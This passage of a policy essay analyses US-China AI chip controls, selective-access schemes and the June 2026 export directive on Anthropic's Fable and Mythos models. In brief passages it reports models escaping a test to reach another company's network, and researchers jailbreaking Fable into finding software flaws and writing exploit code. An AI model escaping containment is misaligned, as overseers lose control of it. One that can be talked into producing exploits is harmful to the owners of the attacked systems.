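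The Chinese government has not made chip sales a condition of all cooperation, either. It agreed to a new AI dialogue in September 2026, after four years of controls, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect. Narrow arrangements such as a hotline need little trust because either side can stop using them without losing much. Training limits or inspections would need much more trust.

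### The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They made some progress on AI safety and none on chips.

| Meeting | AI safety | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | The leaders discussed guardrails | The H200 was on the agenda, with no agreement |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Nothing in China's list of outcomes |
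| Shenzhen, 19 November | A shared commitment to human control | No agreement, and the H200 remained the best chip China could buy |

In Beijing, the United States and China set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations notes that this phrase appears to exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls from the board's work. It is less clear whether rare earths are excluded, since the White House's summary mentions them and China's main account does not. The Next Web observed that both governments' accounts covered chips and rare earths but that the two issues "did not move together".

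The Washington meeting produced the clearest results on AI, though nothing agreed there limits what either country may build. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese government's list, which includes an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the same two measures in nearly the same words but calls the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

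Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The official Chinese account is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on AI safety risks and says that AI must always remain under human control, but the article does not mention military decisions or chips. Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. A commitment to "involve" a human could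 mean anything from careful review to one officer approving a hundred targets an hour. The two leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Sharing safety methods with a rival

Even a state that refuses to sell chips may want its rival's AI to be safe, because the harm from an accident can cross borders. The United States had a similar interest in the safety of Soviet nuclear weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the installation of permissive action links on American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code, so a thief or a rogue officer cannot use it. That December John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would adopt it. The locks would make an unauthorised launch at an American city less likely without making Soviet missiles more powerful.

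Locks on nuclear weapons became harder to share as they became more complicated. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares several cases and argues that a state can pass on a simple safety idea without revealing much, while a complex one requires close contact between engineers, who may disclose secrets. Modern locks are part of a weapon's design, so explaining them in detail can reveal how the weapon works.

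The recipient may be suspicious too. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons, but *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared American locks would contain a hidden kill switch. China had the same worry about Nvidia's H20 chip.

AI safety methods are often harder to separate from capabilities than a lock is from a bomb. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made models far more useful. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size without this training. Giving a rival such a method today would help it build more useful products as well as safer ones.

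*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a joint project would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. It concludes that the best candidates are shared protocols and research on verification, or ways to check that another country is keeping an agreement. A protocol for reporting accidents reveals little about how to build a model. Tests for dangerous skills need more care, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a virus may teach its reader something about making one.

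The race model gives one reason not to share safety methods. Suppose a new method halves the amount by which safety work slows a team, with Δ at 0.2 and e at 0.8. The leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.67 if it keeps the method to itself, but only to 0.5 if both teams have it, because the follower can then overtake more safely. In the model, however, the leader always wins this race and only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, the follower's systems can cause accidents too, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they escaped a test and reached another company's network. The more likely such accidents are, the stronger the case for sharing.

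MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, suggests that the two governments start by exchanging information about risks and ways to reduce them, without expecting an agreement. He proposes that authorised auditors eventually test all models, including Chinese open-weight ones, for cyber and biological dangers and loss of human control. Chinese experts quoted by Geopolitechs fear that joint testing could be used to gather intelligence on Chinese companies, especially if foreigners could inspect model weights or training data. The two countries could avoid this by exchanging test procedures and running them at home, but then each would have to trust the other's results.

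## Ways to give civilians access while limiting military and repressive use

Selective access, in which an exporter sells only to some people in a rival state, would ideally keep most of the civilian benefit and remove most of the danger. In the earlier example, a chip with mostly military benefits was worth −0.8 to the exporter because it gave the rival 6 units of power. Cutting that to 3 units would raise the chip's value to 1.6, so selective access would be worthwhile if enforcing it cost less than 1.6. But hospitals and armies can use the same chips and models, so the exporter has to find out who is using them and keep checking after the sale.

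### Licences for named users and uses

A government can license a sale to one buyer for one purpose. The buyer promises not to resell the product or change its use, and officials may visit to check. The United States has offered a version of this to companies in China since 2007. "Validated end users" can import certain goods without a licence for each shipment if they keep records and accept inspections. Samsung and SK Hynix equipped their Chinese memory-chip factories this way until Washington announced in August 2025 that it would end the arrangement. Washington could stop future shipments, but the machines already delivered stayed in China.

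Inspections require staff and the rival's cooperation. Under a 2004 understanding, American officials visit Chinese buyers with China's Commerce Ministry. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast, the writer Sebastian Mallaby said that only about three US officials were checking China-bound goods for violations. Inspectors may also learn little about how the chips were used before the visit.

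Small licences are safer than large ones. A hundred chips could serve a group of hospitals but would add almost nothing to a frontier training run, so the exporter would lose little even if the hospitals broke the licence terms. With a licence for 100,000 chips, the exporter relies much more on the buyer's honesty.

### Compute rented from the exporter

An exporter can let approved customers use chips remotely, in data centres it controls, instead of shipping the chips to them. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, said on the same podcast that a halt to chip exports takes a few years to have its full effect, while a cloud company could cut off a customer at once. Mallaby replied that this works only if the company knows which customers are Chinese. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers,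 but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

The operator has to be trustworthy too. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The November 2026 rule makes it harder to escape responsibility by passing chips on, since its licence requirement, as Morrison Foerster notes, also binds owners who took no part in the original export.

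A cloud operator can restrict what customers do with its chips as well as which customers it accepts. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks, while a finished model can run on small, separate groups of chips. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could often tell these jobs apart without reading customers' data. A Chinese hospital could then rent enough compute to run a medical model but not enough to train a frontier one. The hospital might still be unable to use the service, because Chinese law restricts sending sensitive personal data abroad.

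### Monitored access to models

A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can check each customer's identity, block dangerous requests and keep records. It can also offer the same model to different customers on different terms. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like attempts at hacking. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that find and repair software flaws.

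These safeguards burden honest users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A company with trade secrets may not want a foreign supplier to store its data that long.

Monitoring fails if users lie about who they are or find a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get around the safeguards. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks. Some harmful requests also look innocent, such as the Chinese police-linked user's request to polish a report. Still, monitoring can separate harmless from harmful uses better than a chip licence can, because the developer can allow a question about cancer and block a request to write a cyberattack on a bank.

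### Chips that report their location

A chip can prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers a trusted server. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can add a delay to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

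Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to do this, so the cost per chip is probably small. Smugglers could disconnect a chip or try to extract its key, so officials would have to treat a chip that stops responding as a possible sign of smuggling and send someone to check.

Location reports would do more to keep chips sold to Malaysia out of China than to keep chips sold to a Chinese hospital away from the army. If the hospital and an army base were 10 kilometres apart, a chip's response times from the two sites would differ by about 0.1 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays would hide. The reports also can't show who is using a chip remotely. To disable a diverted chip, an exporter would also need a remote off switch. Nvidia opposed such switches in August 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them, and China has already objected to chips that might contain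 one.

### Exemptions for civilian services

Governments can also exempt whole categories of civilian services, so companies don't have to apply for permission. US sanctions ban most exports to Iran, but the Treasury has long exempted tools that help Iranians communicate. In September 2022, as protests spread after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of Iran's morality police, the Treasury widened the exemption with General License D-2. The licence covers social media, video calls, online learning, automated translation and the cloud services that support them.

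General License D-2 does not mention AI models or chatbots. A translation app built on a language model would probably qualify, and an online tutor might. It is less clear whether a general-purpose chatbot would, because people use it for much more than communicating. The Treasury could settle this by naming consumer chatbots in the licence. But the licence also excludes software under stricter export controls, so a Commerce Department order like the one on Anthropic's models could still keep out the most capable chatbots.

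As with the exemption for medicine, even a clear licence helps only if companies use it. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, restricted Iranian users in 2019 because of sanctions. It restored full service in January 2021, after two years of work to get its own licence. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude Iran under their own policies, so a licence wouldn't give Iranians access to their services unless the companies changed those policies. Opening a service to the public would also let the police use it.

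The ratings below are rough judgements. They assume a rival like China and a government there that lets its people take part.

| Arrangement | Civilian benefit | Loss of lead | Misuse risk | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips licensed to named users | High, if users get enough chips | High for large sales, low for small ones | High, since use is hard to check | Low |
| Rented compute | Medium to high | Medium, or low if customers can only run models | Medium | High, except for models already trained |
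| Monitored model access | High for individuals, low for developers who want to build models | Low, apart from distillation | Low for most tasks, higher for hacking | High |
| Chips that report location | The same as other chips | Lower only if they prevent smuggling | High inside the rival state | Low without an off switch |
| Exempt civilian services | Medium, if companies offer them | Low | Low to medium | High online, low for downloads |

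### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the danger in detail.

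Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tests, less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the ban did not deny China any capability the report had revealed. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Officials may also have feared that a better jailbreak would expose everything Mythos could do.

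Other accounts of what triggered the order are harder to check. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, and that the order was part of the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Tech Policy Press says one motive was the suspicion that attackers in China could use American models against US critical infrastructure.

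The directive was also legally unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on its power to stop exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. For the first time, it used that power to restrict every foreigner in the world. It also treated answering a user's request as an export, contrary to its long-standing view of remote access. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

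Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Ordinary accounts don't include passport details, and a bank that builds Fable into its software may have thousands of users Anthropic never deals with. The order even applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American developers as high as 70%, though some of them will have become citizens.

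The department restored access in two steps. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the Mythos restrictions. Anthropic said the partners were a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available worldwide the next day.

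By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding requests. In a letter cited by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them. The settlement therefore controlled what members of the public could do with Fable, regardless of their nationality. Mythos stayed limited to approved organisations.

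The order hurt allies as well as rivals. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. G7 governments then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the best models. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, called the ban irrelevant to the real cyber risks and thought it would push European and Asian customers towards other suppliers.

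The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised that no border could stop its use. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this and similar releases in Brazil and Japan as responses to the ban, but developers cannot build such models in a day, so the ban can only have affected the timing and the advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among its top models in 2026. Much of that growth probably had other causes, such as low prices.

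Nineteen days is too short to tell how many customers left for good, but the episode showed that selective access needs preparation. If Anthropic and the department had agreed beforehand on a list of trusted organisations and a way to verify their staff, Mythos could have stayed available to the people repairing software while officials investigated.

### Atoms for Peace and the non-proliferation bargain

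Governments have tried to share a dangerous technology selectively before. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to spread the benefits of nuclear energy and to ensure that its help did not serve military purposes.

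The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this into a formal bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament.

India's nuclear test showed how a promise of peaceful use could fail without inspections. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not provide for international inspections. India never signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The promise was also ambiguous about whether explosions could count as peaceful, since the United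 States itself had spent years studying their use for digging canals.

Canada cut off nuclear aid within days, but India already had the reactor and knew how to run it, and did so until 2010. The supplier countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter conditions for later sales. An AI exporter that sells chips for a vaguely defined "civilian use" would make much the same mistake.

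Researchers disagree about how much civilian nuclear aid contributed to the spread of weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received more aid were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. He argued that such programmes make a country more capable of building a bomb, but also make an attempt easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions. Both findings can be right, because Fuhrmann studied aid and Miller studied power programmes.

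Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped keep the number down, but so did American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb. Inspections missed a good deal. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites.

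### Whether AI is easier to inspect

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an agency for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would set safety standards, check the largest data centres and help more countries share the benefits. A companion agreement would deny advanced chips to countries whose AI rules the agency had not approved.

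Some features of AI would help inspectors. Belfield notes that each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies. Frontier data centres are also huge, and he expected the largest training run of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, enough for a city of a million people. An agency could register each chip when it leaves the factory and later send coded challenges to random chips. A chip busy with a secret training run might not answer in time. The inspector would not see any of the owner's data.

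What happens inside the data centre is harder to check. Nuclear inspectors can measure how close a country's uranium is to weapons grade, because uranium-235, the form of the metal that sustains a chain reaction, usually makes up 3–5% of the uranium in power-station fuel and about 90% in weapons. They can also weigh nuclear material. If someone removes 8 kilograms of plutonium, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb, the stock shrinks by that amount. But copying a model for the army leaves the original in place. The same model can also serve a hospital and a military targeting unit on the same day.

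Efficient training weakens inspections further. Belfield's plan relies on frontier models continuing to need enormous training runs. An agency that watched only the largest runs would have missed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly matched Grok 4 with a tiny fraction of the compute Grok 4 used. Inspectors could probably verify a limit on giant data centres but would find it much harder to verify a promise never to use a model for war or repression.

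### Access in return for restraint

A nuclear-style bargain with China would have to offer something China lacks. Most countries that joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty could not easily build reactors on their own, but China already makes chips and good models. Mallaby suggests that the United States and China act more like the two nuclear superpowers. They would limit the release of dangerous models' weights at home and supply AI to countries that agreed not to publish such weights.

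McGuire doubts that China would take part in good faith, because its leaders see arms control as a method the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union. He adds that China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. He argues that both governments want to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, so they could cooperate on that without the United States supplying technology. McGuire helped design the controls and has reason to defend them. Mallaby is more hopeful, partly because he heard serious debate about keeping AI under human control on a visit to China, though the people he met do not decide Chinese security policy.

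*Before parity*, a China Books Review essay written before the May 2026 summit, proposes a narrower arrangement in which selected Chinese companies that are important to the economy could have Mythos search their software for flaws. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, with a cap on how much each company could use the model. In exchange, China would show restraint in cyberspace, for instance by not targeting civilian infrastructure.

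This would give Chinese banks and their customers protection while keeping the weights under American control. The cap would limit distillation, and the United States could end the tests at any time. But it would also close some of the security flaws that American spies use, and restraint is hard to verify because governments can hide or deny their attacks. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye later reported a sharp drop in Chinese intrusions, but it dated the start of the decline to 2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

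The offer would also become less valuable to China as Chinese models improved. Suppose access is worth 5 units a month to China, and breaking its promise is worth another 8 a month for the three months before the United States finds out and ends access. Cheating would then gain China 24. If its own models need 12 months to catch up, China would lose nine months of access, worth 45, and would do better to keep its promise. If they need only six months, it would lose three months of access, worth 15, and would do better to cheat. Access to a single model is therefore weak leverage when the American lead is about half a year. A series of offers, each for the newest model, would give China more reason to keep its word.

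China might refuse anyway, because its companies would have to show their code, including its flaws, to engineers from a rival state. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Chinese officials who knew this would have good reason to refuse, whatever Anthropic promised. China's government also limited purchases of H200 chips, which its companies could have run without American supervision, so it would probably be even warier of a monitored service. Graylin and Rosenwasser take China's reluctance to buy the chips as a sign that it is not racing at full speed towards human-level AI. If they are right, early access would be less valuable to China.

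If China refuses an offer, the United States loses little, and Beijing bears more of the responsibility for the lost benefits. The two sides could make refusal less likely by letting a company from a third country run the tests, or by having Chinese engineers submit only the parts of their code that are already public. Some benefits can reach civilians without the rival government's agreement. If an American company uses Mythos to repair a widely used browser or operating system, people in Shanghai and Tehran who install the update get the repair too.
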